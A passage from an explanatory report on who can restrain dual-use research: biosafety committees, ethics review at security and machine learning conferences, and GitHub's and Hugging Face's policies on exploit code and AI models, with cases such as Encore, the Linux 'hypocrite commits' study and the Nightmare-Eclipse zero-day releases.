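Other authorities can fill part of the gap. In Boston, the city's health commission approved an experiment that the university itself had paid for. Perhaps few other cities have the staff to do this well, and a company could move to a place with weaker rules. Participants in the Reno workshop feared that research would move in this way if federal policy covered only federally funded work. Richard Ebright, the molecular biologist who had criticised the H5N1 experiments, told the *New York Times* that new recommendations would achieve nothing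 unless the government made them legally binding.

### Should universities review their own research?

A university appoints the members of its biosafety committee and gains grants, papers and prestige from the research they review. The rule on conflicts of interest excludes people who work on a project, but not their friends in neighboring laboratories. On a committee as large as Boston's, the other members could easily outvote two outside members. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug and others, who found that high-status lead researchers often resist safety requirements. NIH learns of many problems only if the institution reports them.

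The argument for local review is that people on site know things a distant panel would miss. The Boston committee's decision on dengue and Zika is a good example. On paper, the team included someone with the right experience, but the committee checked and learned that this person could no longer take part. The university had also inspected some of the laboratories on the agenda a month earlier.

The case for letting local experts decide is stronger when the risk is an accident. They know the rooms, equipment and staff, and their own colleagues would be among the first to fall ill. Public minutes and incident reports can expose a lax committee while leaving the decision with people who understand the laboratory.

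A local committee's knowledge of its laboratories is much less of an advantage when an experiment could start a pandemic or help someone make a weapon. Most of the harm would fall on people far from the university, and knowing a laboratory well does not help anyone predict how a stranger will use its results. An outside body should make those decisions, with the local committee supplying the facts. The national review body in the July 2026 policy partly meets this need for federally funded projects, but the local committee may still be the only reviewer of a privately funded project at the same university.

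## Do ethics rules at computer security conferences stop harmful research?

Ethics rules at computer security conferences can keep a harmful study out of the field's most prestigious proceedings, but they cannot stop it from being carried out, because reviewers first see the work when it is finished. Biosafety committees see an experiment before it starts. Conference rules can still prevent harm if authors warn the people at risk before a paper appears, or if researchers who fear rejection plan their next project differently.

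### Why four conferences matter so much

Computer scientists publish their most prestigious work in conference proceedings rather than journals, as Narayanan and Zevenbergen explain in *No Encore for Encore?*. At each conference, a programme committee of researchers, led by programme chairs, reviews the submissions. The four highest-ranked conferences in computer security are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

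Rejection from a security conference can harm a researcher's career. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes a conference chair who would not blame authors for gaming the review system, since an author may be "somebody whose job depends on getting these papers in". He puts the acceptance rate at USENIX Security at about 17%. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study published at CCS in November 2026, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers about ethics rules. Two of them said that papers published elsewhere after an ethical rejection had "basically no impact" and did not count towards an academic career.

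A refusal therefore hurts the author but does little to keep the result from readers, because the author can spread it without any of the four conferences. USENIX, which runs USENIX Security, lets authors give talks, post a preprint and publicly disclose vulnerabilities while their paper is under review, according to its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

### Encore

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) describes a way to measure internet censorship without recruiting people in each country. Website owners added a line of code to their pages. When someone visited, the code made the visitor's browser try to load material from another site that might be blocked, and report whether it had succeeded. Visitors saw no sign of this and had not consented to it. By January 2015, at least 17 volunteers had installed the code, and the researchers had measurements from 88,260 internet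 addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran.

A government that records visits to banned sites might blame the browser's owner for them. According to the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the team discussed this danger with others during the project and then reduced it by limiting its tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which ordinary web pages often contact anyway.

The paper went to SIGCOMM, a prestigious networking conference outside the four. Its programme committee worried that users could face reprisals in countries without due process, and thought that most people living under censorship would have refused to take part. After heated debate, it accepted the paper in 2015 but, for the first time at SIGCOMM, printed a statement above the abstract saying that it did not endorse the technique or the experiments.

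The committee said it would have rejected the paper unread if the authors had not consulted their institutional review boards (IRBs), the university panels that protect people involved in research. They had, and the boards had not flagged the work as unethical. But Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that IRBs are generally set up for medical and social research, and that IRBs and computer scientists often confuse each other. The pair judged Encore fairly favourably, finding significant benefits and some potential harms that the researchers could reduce, but thought the project could have been more open with users.

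NDSS attached such a statement to a 2021 paper on tracking web users. Researchers still disagree about the practice. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed saw it as a useful warning, while others thought it set a bad precedent by letting authors publish anyway. A statement also reaches only people who read the official version. Burnett and Feamster (2014) had posted a preprint of the Encore paper, without a warning, ten months before the conference.

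### The "hypocrite commits" study

The second case, in 2021, caused more anger. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed changes to Linux, the widely used open-source operating system, without the consent of the maintainers who review its code. IEEE S&P accepted their paper, known as "Hypocrite Commits" (a commit is a change to a project's code).

In April 2021 the Linux maintainers barred contributions from the university and began re-examining its earlier ones. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and the authors apologised and withdrew the paper before the conference. The programme chairs published a statement about the case, and IEEE S&P set up an ethics committee for its 2022 conference.

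Peer reviewers had accepted the study, and publication stopped only after the Linux maintainers it had deceived protested publicly. The maintainers could also impose a penalty themselves, because they decide whose code enters Linux. Their ban, like the NIH penalties for breaking biosafety rules, applied to a whole university, so colleagues and administrators had a reason to care.

The harm in this case, and the risk in Encore, came from doing the research. Critics of the H5N1 and horsepox papers feared instead that readers would misuse the methods. Rejecting a paper after an experiment on unwitting people can punish its authors and discourage similar experiments, but it cannot protect the people already involved.

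### From the Menlo Report to ethics committees

Security researchers were arguing about ethics well before either case. In the 2000s they debated whether they could infiltrate botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control. That debate led to the Menlo Report, published in 2012, which adapted the principles of medical research ethics to computing. It has four:

- respect for persons, which includes seeking their informed consent
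- beneficence, which means weighing probable harms against benefits and reducing the harms
- justice, which means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly
- respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open and accountable

In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX suggested applying these principles to each person or group the work might affect. Encore shows how the principles can conflict, since knowledge about censorship may benefit millions of people while the risk falls on users who never agreed to take it.

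The conferences were slow to mention the report. None of the four referred to it in a call for papers, the document that invites submissions and sets the rules, until IEEE S&P did so in 2022. Interviewees thought it gave little practical guidance and focused too much on the problems of its time. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked it as archived, and the field has no generally accepted replacement.

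Formal review of ethics grew up separately at each conference, as Hantke and colleagues found:

| Conference | First call for papers to mention ethics | Who reviewed ethical concerns in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee |
| NDSS | 2015 | Ethics committee |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | Ethics committee |
| CCS | 2017 | Chairs of each subject track |

When programme committees were small enough to meet in one room, members could raise ethical concerns about any paper before deciding on it. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, so the conferences now depend on reviewers to flag problems. If a reviewer flags a paper, one or two members of the ethics committee read it and send the authors questions through the submission website. The committee then makes a recommendation, but it has no formal power to reject a paper. The programme chairs make the final decision.

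A reviewer focused on the technical argument may miss an ethical problem, and then the ethics committee never sees the paper. One interviewee suggested committees should also check a random sample of papers. Limited expertise is another weakness, though USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members. Two interviewees said this worked well.

### Telling the vendor first

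Publishing a paper about a flaw in a product can do harm, because attackers may read it before anyone has fixed the flaw. Security researchers try to prevent this through coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the vendor, the company responsible for the product, about the flaw and allow time for a fix before telling the public.

Ethics committees can do the most good here, even though they get involved late. Authors who have not contacted the vendor can often still do so during the rebuttal, when they answer reviewers' criticisms. For the first round of USENIX Security 2027, the rebuttal period ended on 12 November 2026 and final papers are due on 14 January, which leaves two months to warn a vendor. Authors can also ask for an embargo until the symposium opens in August, which extends this to nine months. The NSABB recommended this kind of delay for biology, with a clear endpoint and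 useful work done in the meantime.

Interviewees thought the field had more experience with disclosure than with any other ethical question, but they did not want rigid rules. Some vendors have broken embargoes, and hardware makers may need much longer than software companies. A fixed deadline could therefore be too generous to one company and impossible for another to meet.

USENIX also requires authors to publish the code and data behind an accepted paper if these can safely be made public. The journal editors faced a similar conflict in their 2003 statement, which promised both reproducible papers and restraint. USENIX allows exceptions for "adversarial risk", among other reasons, and asks authors to show the withheld material to reviewers in confidence if possible. This lets a few experts check the work without giving everyone a tool, but other scientists have to trust those experts.

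### Has the field become more careful?

Hantke and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to trace how the rules changed and what researchers think of them. They read 99 calls for papers issued by the four conferences between 1998 and 2025, along with 12 annual messages from USENIX Security's chairs. They also collected 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. They interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten junior ones.

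The team also searched papers published between 2000 and 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". The terms were largely absent until the late 2000s. By 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The count predates 2025, when USENIX Security required every author to discuss ethics.

The trend shows that security papers came to discuss ethics routinely, but not that researchers behaved better. Hantke and colleagues warn that the rise may partly reflect growth in subjects such as human-centred security, where people already wrote about ethics. They also found no clear jump in discussion of ethics after the Menlo Report or after the conferences first mentioned ethics. One senior researcher did see a change in conduct, saying that questionable studies were possible 15 years ago but "we can't do them today".

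Interviewees gave four main purposes for the rules: limiting harm to the outside world, building shared norms, guiding individual researchers and protecting the field's reputation. Eighteen of the 20 mentioned shared norms or the guidance of individuals. The other two were also the ones who thought the rules had already achieved their goals. Many researchers evidently want the rules to educate researchers as well as prevent harm. A conference can still educate researchers after a study is finished, though it is often too late to prevent harm.

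Nearly all agreed that conferences need the right to reject unethical work as a last resort. One junior researcher disagreed when the findings are important, because publishing them lets many people look for a remedy. Hantke and colleagues add that if a result stays unpublished, someone else may repeat the harmful experiment. But a conference that accepts the paper shows ambitious researchers that a good enough result excuses the method. That objection seems stronger when people were harmed without their consent, since a conference can warn the public about a danger without giving the authors a prestigious publication.

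The interviews are better evidence of the reasoning behind the rules than of how common each opinion is. The researchers interviewed only twenty people, and those who care about ethics were probably more likely to volunteer. They also approached only people who had published at or helped to run these conferences, which left out anyone who stayed away because of the ethics rules.

### What the mandatory ethics section caught

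USENIX Security 2025 was the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX allowed an extra page for this section and a statement about sharing code and data. Authors also had to attest that they had done the research ethically and had ethical plans for after publication. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of the year's two cycles, mainly because of missing ethics sections.

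The USENIX chairs, in a message quoted by Doupé, said they administratively rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Those policies covered ethics sections but also such things as length, formatting and anonymity. The chairs gave no separate figure for missing ethics sections, and the total does not measure how many studies reviewers thought harmful.

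If the rate of over 20% refers to the 245 administrative rejections, the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second cycle would then have had more than 1,160 submissions and an administrative rejection rate of about 9% at most. Authors apparently learned the rule quickly, perhaps helped by clearer instructions. For the second cycle, USENIX specified that the ethics discussion needed its own section, with a set title, just before the references.

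Checking whether a paper has an ethics section cannot separate dangerous work from harmless work, because a reckless experiment passes with the right heading and a proof about encryption fails without it. One programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the automatic rejections. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers, and some authors used language models to write the section. A senior researcher compared this to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

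The requirement had a good argument behind it. One interviewee said that the worst ethical problems come in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to them, and those authors will skip a voluntary section. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them to reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that thinking as a starting point for new papers. This habit could prevent harm in a later project, though a few recollections are not enough to tell how often it does.

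For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required an analysis of everyone the research might affect, on a separate page. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) was written to help authors comply. In July 2026, USENIX dropped the requirement for the 2027 symposium. It still strongly encourages an ethics appendix, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to need little analysis, which would let authors and reviewers concentrate on work with new or substantial risks.

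Hantke and colleagues recommend the opposite, a mandatory section with clearly defined exceptions. They suggest that authors could answer four short questions: who might be affected, how, what they did to reduce the harm and why they went ahead. Some interviewees preferred a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Either would make every author think about ethics without having to write a page about a harmless proof. It is too early to know whether reviewers are missing more problems under USENIX's relaxed rule. In the first round under that rule, early rejections were due on 6 October 2026 and the remaining decisions on 3 December.

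The ethics committees' own files would provide better evidence. If the conferences published anonymised decisions, as Hantke and colleagues suggest, outsiders could see how many papers reviewers flagged, what the authors changed and which papers the chairs refused because of harm. Authors would also learn what the committees allow, which they often have to guess now. Narayanan and Zevenbergen worry that this uncertainty leads some authors to abandon research that a committee would have accepted.

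### When conferences disagree

One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. If each conference independently refused a dangerous paper nine times out of ten, an author who tried all four would still have a 34% chance of publishing it. The true figure may well be lower, because many of the same people review for all four. Trying several conferences also takes time, because USENIX forbids submitting a paper to two conferences at once and a full review there takes about 100 days.

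A committee shared by all four conferences would remove most of the inconsistency. Hantke and colleagues told interviewees to ignore practical difficulties when rating this idea, and it averaged 4 out of 5. Several interviewees raised difficulties anyway. Different organisations run the conferences, on tight schedules, and someone would have to pay for the committee and answer for its decisions. One mistaken refusal would also keep a paper out of every conference that matters to a career. Some interviewees therefore preferred a shared body that would set common principles and leave decisions on individual papers to each conference.

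A more modest reform would be for conferences to share information about refusals. USENIX already allows its chairs to show confidential submissions to the chairs of other conferences to catch duplicate submissions. Conferences could use a similar channel for papers refused because of serious harm. They could also require authors to disclose an earlier ethical rejection. IEEE S&P went further in 2016 and required anyone who submitted more than three papers to list the places that had already considered each one and attach all the reviews. The next committee would then know why the previous one had refused the paper, and could still disagree.

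### Review before the work is done

None of these reforms would have protected the Linux maintainers, who needed someone to question the study before it began. Researchers have proposed registering studies in advance, as medical researchers do, and setting up federated review boards to examine projects early. Hantke and colleagues want a steering body for the whole field, whose work could include advising on difficult projects while researchers are still designing them.

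Conferences have had little success with voluntary advice. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees about their ideas, but at least four senior ones thought the committees had no time for this. Two interviewees recalled an earlier service for authors with ethical questions, which closed because few people used it. It may also have missed the researchers who most needed it, since those who ask for advice have already noticed a problem.

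The conferences could instead make early review a condition of submission. SIGCOMM came close to this in 2015. Its committee would have rejected the Encore paper unread if the authors had not gone to their IRBs. Under such a rule, researchers who need the publication would have to seek approval first, just as those who need NIH money have to satisfy a biosafety committee. But Encore shows that approval is only as reliable as the board's understanding of the technology. Many countries have no IRBs, and CCS, which no longer strictly requires their approval, asks authors to reason about ethics for themselves.

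A condition of this kind would therefore need technically competent boards open to researchers everywhere. To keep the boards' workload manageable, it could cover only experiments on live systems or unwitting people, where rejecting the paper afterwards cannot prevent the harm, and leave software flaws to coordinated disclosure. Researchers would still have to recognise that the condition applied to their project, and the Minnesota researchers might have described theirs as a study of software.

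## Can GitHub keep exploit code out of circulation?

GitHub cannot keep exploit code out of circulation. It can remove the code from its own website, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can post it elsewhere. Security researchers can publish a working attack without a conference, and many do so by uploading the code to GitHub, where programmers store, share and jointly develop software. Strangers can use the code within minutes. Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, so GitHub sometimes has to decide whether to host code that attacks Microsoft's products.

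### What a code host controls

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for example to gain control of someone else's computer. Researchers often write a simple one, called a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real. A code host such as GitHub or GitLab stores the files and gives them a public address. It can delete a file, hide it from people who have not logged in, or close the owner's account, but it cannot control copies. Both sites are built on software called Git, which normally gives everyone who copies a project all of its files and earlier versions, so any copy can replace the original.

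Defenders have good reasons to want exploits public. An administrator can run one against the company's servers to check that an update has fixed the flaw. Makers of security software study exploits to learn how to detect them. Metasploit, a large public collection of exploits, is a standard tool for testing an organisation's defences.

Attackers can read the same code, so the risk depends heavily on when it is published. If the vendor has already issued a fix, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. If no fix exists, the flaw is known as a zero-day, and most users can do little except wait for one, a situation that coordinated disclosure aims to avoid.

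### The Exchange removal in March 2021

In early March 2021 Microsoft announced and fixed several flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that Chinese state-linked hackers were already using to break into organisations around the world. About a week later a researcher, Nguyen Jang, released on GitHub a proof-of-concept exploit derived from those fixes. It disappeared after six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021).

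GitHub said it had disabled the code because its rules prohibited "active" exploits and attackers were actively exploiting the flaw the code demonstrated. A spokesperson said the company recognised the educational value of such code and was trying to balance it against everyone else's safety (CyberScoop, *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*).

Some critics alleged that GitHub removed the code only because it targeted Microsoft, and that it left up similar exploits for other companies' software. Others replied that GitHub had also removed exploits for other vendors' products, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates*. It is also unclear who made the decision, since GitHub said it was applying its own rules but The Record attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team. A few examples on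 either side cannot show whether GitHub favored Microsoft. That would require comparing how often GitHub removed equally dangerous exploits for Microsoft products and for other companies' products.

Whatever GitHub's motives, analysts disagreed about whether publishing the code would improve security. Nguyen said it would prompt organisations to install the updates. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and designed Microsoft's first scheme for paying people who report flaws, also thought that exploit code could push them to do so. Other analysts answered that some small organisations could not update quickly, however strong the incentive. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary suggested that researchers study exploits privately and publish only advice on defence.

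Removal was easier to justify here than in most cases because a mass attack was under way, and all 56 FBI field offices were investigating it. But the state-linked hackers already had their own exploits, so removing Nguyen's could hinder only criminals who did not yet have one. By 11 March, the security researcher Florian Roth had pointed out that another website still carried the code. GitHub later allowed Nguyen and others to upload it again.

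### How GitHub rewrote its rule

The dispute led GitHub to publish a draft policy in late April 2021 and ask for comments. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, by GitHub's chief security officer, Hanley (2021), distinguished "actively harmful content" from code "at rest" that supports research. Most respondents disliked the draft. GitHub adopted a revised version in June and summarised it in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*.

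| | April 2021 draft | June 2021 revision | Today's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research code | Generally allowed | Explicitly allowed, with good intentions assumed | The same |
| What GitHub forbids | Content containing exploits "in support of" ongoing attacks that cause harm | Use of GitHub "in direct support of" unlawful attacks that cause technical harm | The same |
| When GitHub may restrict research code | If it still poses a risk and GitHub receives reports of abuse | To disrupt an attack that uses GitHub to distribute the code | In rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt such an attack |
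| Protection for the owner | No appeals process spelled out | Right to appeal | Right to appeal, with restrictions temporary where feasible |

Objections to the draft explain most of these changes. Jason Lang of the security company TrustedSec thought that GitHub was appointing itself to police what counts as harm. One person might apply the wording to a single proof of concept and another to all of Metasploit. Robert Graham of Errata Security said that hackers' attacks already downloaded his code automatically, which would technically put him in breach. Under such a rule, a researcher's compliance depends on what strangers do with the work. GitHub responded by forbidding direct support for attacks and defining technical harm to include downtime, data loss and physical damage.

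Under its current policy, GitHub usually restricts research code by requiring people to log in to see it. It removes code only as a last resort, when a login barrier is impossible. GitHub also promises to contact the owner where it can, and recommends that researchers label hazardous code and give a contact address for complaints.

This rule targets active attacks, not dangerous knowledge. A login page barely inconveniences someone who wants to study an exploit, but it can break an attacker's program that fetches the file automatically from a public address. GitHub restricts only the copy that attackers are using and says it does not aim to remove other copies from the site permanently. An extremely dangerous exploit can therefore stay public if nobody is abusing it, while a milder one may be put behind a login because a large criminal campaign is downloading it from GitHub. When the NSABB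 reviewed the H5N1 papers, it instead considered what a reader might do with the information.

The same distinction explains why GitHub treats npm differently. Programs install ready-made components from npm automatically, and GitHub regards it as a place for running code rather than studying it.

GitHub said it removed the Exchange exploit because attackers were exploiting the flaw. That would probably not be enough under its current policy. Attackers would have to be getting Nguyen's code itself from GitHub and abusing it on a very wide scale.

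### Two bans in one week

A researcher calling himself Nightmare-Eclipse, or Chaotic Eclipse, tested the new rule in 2026. Starting in April, he published exploits for six unpatched Windows flaws on GitHub. GitHub removed his account around 23 May. He moved the code to GitLab, which suspended him on 26 or 27 May, according to Notebookcheck's *Nightmare Eclipse banned from GitHub and GitLab, vows July 14 attack* (2026).

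Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* notes that GitHub did not specify a reason. Notebookcheck reports that GitLab's reason was that weaponised zero-day exploit code was being hosted. GitLab prohibits using its service to deliver malicious programs or as a base for attacks. Its exceptions include malware for research purposes, but it evidently did not think that exception applied.

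On 27 May Microsoft published a statement, *A shared responsibility* (2026), which does not mention either account. The company said nobody had shared the details with it beforehand, and that releasing such code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". It added that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity", which many researchers took as a threat. According to The Stack, Microsoft later said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing security research, and acknowledged that some of its dealings with researchers had fallen short.

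Nightmare-Eclipse blamed Microsoft for the loss of his GitHub account. He said the company had also deleted the account he used to report flaws and had never paid him. He claims to have reported the flaws before publishing them, which Microsoft denies (Simpson, *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2026). The security company Barracuda Networks called him a malicious actor with a personal grievance. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, was more critical of Microsoft. In Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026), he describes coordinated disclosure as "a reciprocal contract" and complains that Microsoft defended only the half that binds researchers.

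GitHub's policy on exploits does not clearly justify removing the account. Attackers had used some of the code, and Microsoft's advisories confirm live attacks using the first three flaws, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more*. But Microsoft had fixed one of those flaws in April and the other two on 21 May, about two days before the account disappeared. The remaining three had no fix at the end of May, and nobody had confirmed an attack that used them. If GitHub meant to disrupt an ongoing attack, it acted after the first three flaws were fixed and before any confirmed attack on the others. The policy also describes temporary limits on particular files, not the removal of a whole account. GitHub may have relied on a different rule or known of attacks it did not disclose. Without an explanation from GitHub, outsiders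 cannot tell whether it followed its policy.

The suspicion of a conflict of interest was stronger than in 2021 because this time GitHub gave no reason. GitLab's decision counts somewhat against that suspicion. Microsoft does not own GitLab, which reached the same decision within days, so a host with no stake in Windows could also find this material unacceptable. But GitLab's decision does not show why GitHub acted.

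### What happened after July

Neither ban stopped the releases. Nightmare-Eclipse went on publishing from a personal blog, which Notebookcheck considers as effective as a code host for anyone willing to maintain it. He had promised something dramatic for 14 July, the date of Microsoft's monthly security updates, but he published another release in June, within hours of that month's updates, according to *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026). He published another within hours of the July updates, according to *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted ten releases by 13 August.

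In September he turned to other companies, releasing exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). He also revealed his identity and, according to *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026), said that he had worked on Microsoft's security response team and that the company had dismissed him. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a further release later that month, and *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) described another on 13 November. Together, these reports put the total at 15 or more exploits, at least nine of them published after he had lost both accounts.

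The bans may even have helped him. On 29 May he wrote that several researchers had contacted him after the recent events and that some had given him flaws they had found. This is only his account, and Microsoft's apparent legal threat may have angered them more than the bans did. But a host that removes code on behalf of an unpopular vendor risks creating sympathy for the person who posted it. Moussouris argues that threats from vendors also encourage researchers to tell nobody about a flaw, which she considers far worse than publishing it. In a survey that Simpson cites, 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor.

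### Deepfake tools and AI models

In April 2024, GitHub proposed a stricter approach to some AI software. It would ban projects that are designed for, or "suggest in any way", the use of synthetic media to create non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, GitHub cited that year's elections and several prominent cases of sexual deepfakes as its reasons.

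GitHub compared this proposal to its exploit policy, since both leave room for dual-use research. But research exploits stay up until attackers abuse them widely through GitHub, whereas a deepfake tool could break the proposed rule before anyone had used it. The proposed test is the project's purpose and how its authors present it. This makes sense for software built to undress people in photographs, which has hardly any defensive use. It is less effective against a general image generator, which can produce the same pictures without its authors ever mentioning them. A developer could also keep the code and delete the incriminating description.

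Hugging Face, the best-known host for AI models, faces the same problem with model weights, the numbers that make up most of a trained model and determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Model owners can require users to share their contact details and wait for approval, which is a form of managed access, and the company can also disable a model. Its content guidelines, announced in June 2023, emphasise consent and prohibit sexual content made without the agreement of the people it depicts.

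Hugging Face had used this power a year earlier. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. He had also let it post thousands of messages there without telling readers that a machine wrote them. After researchers protested, Hugging Face disabled access within days, but people had already downloaded the model and copies continued to circulate.

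### How much does removal slow copying?

The effect of a removal depends mostly on how quickly the host acts. Suppose each person who downloads a file has a 1% chance of reposting it elsewhere. If 20 people download it before the host removes it, the chance that at least one reposts it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If 200 people do, the chance is about 87%. These figures are invented, but popular exploits attract attention quickly, and six hours was long enough for the Exchange code to reach another site. In the Nightmare-Eclipse case, the author reposted the files himself, so even an instant removal would have failed.

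Removal still breaks links and automated downloads, and it makes the code harder to find for people who do not know where else to look. It probably hinders unskilled attackers the most, and it hardly hinders state agencies or organised criminal groups. The largest AI models may be somewhat easier to contain than exploits, because they take up hundreds of gigabytes and few people can store or run them. This does not apply to small models, which can run on a home computer.

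Judged by the five conditions for an effective gatekeeper, a code host has plenty of authority over its own site but controls nothing that a determined researcher needs. Hosts could use that authority better by acting together, since a shared decision would keep exploit code off the other large sites too. But that would give a few companies, including Microsoft-owned GitHub, more control over which security research people can easily find, and researchers could still post exploits on personal blogs.

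GitHub could also act sooner, for example by holding back exploits for unpatched flaws until a fix is available. Such a rule would restrict dangerous knowledge itself, and researchers would object that it lets a slow vendor keep its customers uninformed. That objection is reasonable, and GitHub's present policy is largely consistent with it. But under that policy GitHub waits for very widespread abuse, and by then many of the people it would most like to stop already have the code.

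## What can ethics reviewers at machine learning conferences refuse?

Ethics reviewers at machine learning conferences cannot refuse a paper. They give a second reading to submissions flagged for possible harm or misconduct, then advise the programme committee, which decides. Programme committees very rarely reject a paper because it is dangerous, although they reject many for other offences. In March 2026 one conference rejected 497 submissions because some of their authors had used language models when reviewing other people's papers, after agreeing not to.

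Machine learning researchers, like computer security researchers, publish much of their most prestigious work at a few conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Specialists in language software also publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

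### From impact statements to a Code of Ethics

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring all authors to write a statement of their work's broader impact, both good and bad. The organisers also warned in the *Call For Papers* (2020) that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for instance if its primary purpose was "harm or injury".

NeurIPS first planned to give ethics reviewers something close to a veto. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), a flagged paper would need their positive assessment before the committee could accept it. The chairs' report, quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), says that a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The committee rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven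 on conditions, such as revising the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset.

The chairs took a gentler approach in 2021. They made the impact statement optional, added a checklist on research practice, and sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers even if they were likely to be rejected on technical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". The chairs rejected one paper from the main track because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. They conditionally accepted eight others, all of which eventually appeared.

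NeurIPS drafted a code of ethics in 2022 and adopted it in 2023. The current version, in the handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), covers the treatment of participants and data as well as the consequences of the research. Few of its clauses forbid anything. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates illegal activity. Under most of the other clauses, authors should consider risks, tell readers about them and take precautions. Models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards that control their use, and authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

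The weapons rule excludes little dual-use research, because the harmful use is rarely the primary goal. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) mentions machine learning methods for drug discovery that can also help design biochemical weapons. A paper on such a method would not break the rule, so someone would have to judge whether its benefits justified the risk.

### One flagged paper, from submission to decision

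Suppose a team submits a paper to NeurIPS 2026 on making language models much better at finding software flaws. The authors fill in the checklist but do not have to write a section on broader impact. Several technical reviewers then read the paper, and an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees their work. The chair or any of the reviewers can flag the paper for ethics review.

The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including "safety and security", on which a reviewer can consult an ethics expert. It has a separate box for clear problems that don't need an expert. NeurIPS asks reviewers not to lower their scores while they wait for an ethics review, because they should flag a paper only if it would deserve rejection should the concern prove correct.

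In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July. Reviewers read each anonymous submission and have to rely on what its authors disclose. They describe the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The authors can reply but may not submit a revised paper at this stage, so they can only promise changes.

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS "do not have the authority to reject papers", according to the conference's handbook. The programme committee considers their comments alongside the technical reviews, and in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. After past rejections of this kind, NeurIPS invited the authors to revise their work and resubmit it.

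If the team merely failed to discuss how others might misuse its method, the handbook leaves the response to the committee, which can ask for a revision in the final version or reject the paper "with encouragement to submit to another conference". Such a rejection would amount to recommending venue shopping. The method may also have been online for months by the time the committee decides, since NeurIPS accepts papers already available as preprints.

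NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after publishing it. If the authors violated the code, it can revoke the paper's published status, inform their institutions and share their names with other conferences.

### How many papers reach ethics review?

The NeurIPS chairs' reports give these figures:

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Ethics reviewers | Outcome on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
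| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed, total flags not given | 22 | 4 rejections, 7 conditional acceptances |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejection, 8 conditional acceptances |
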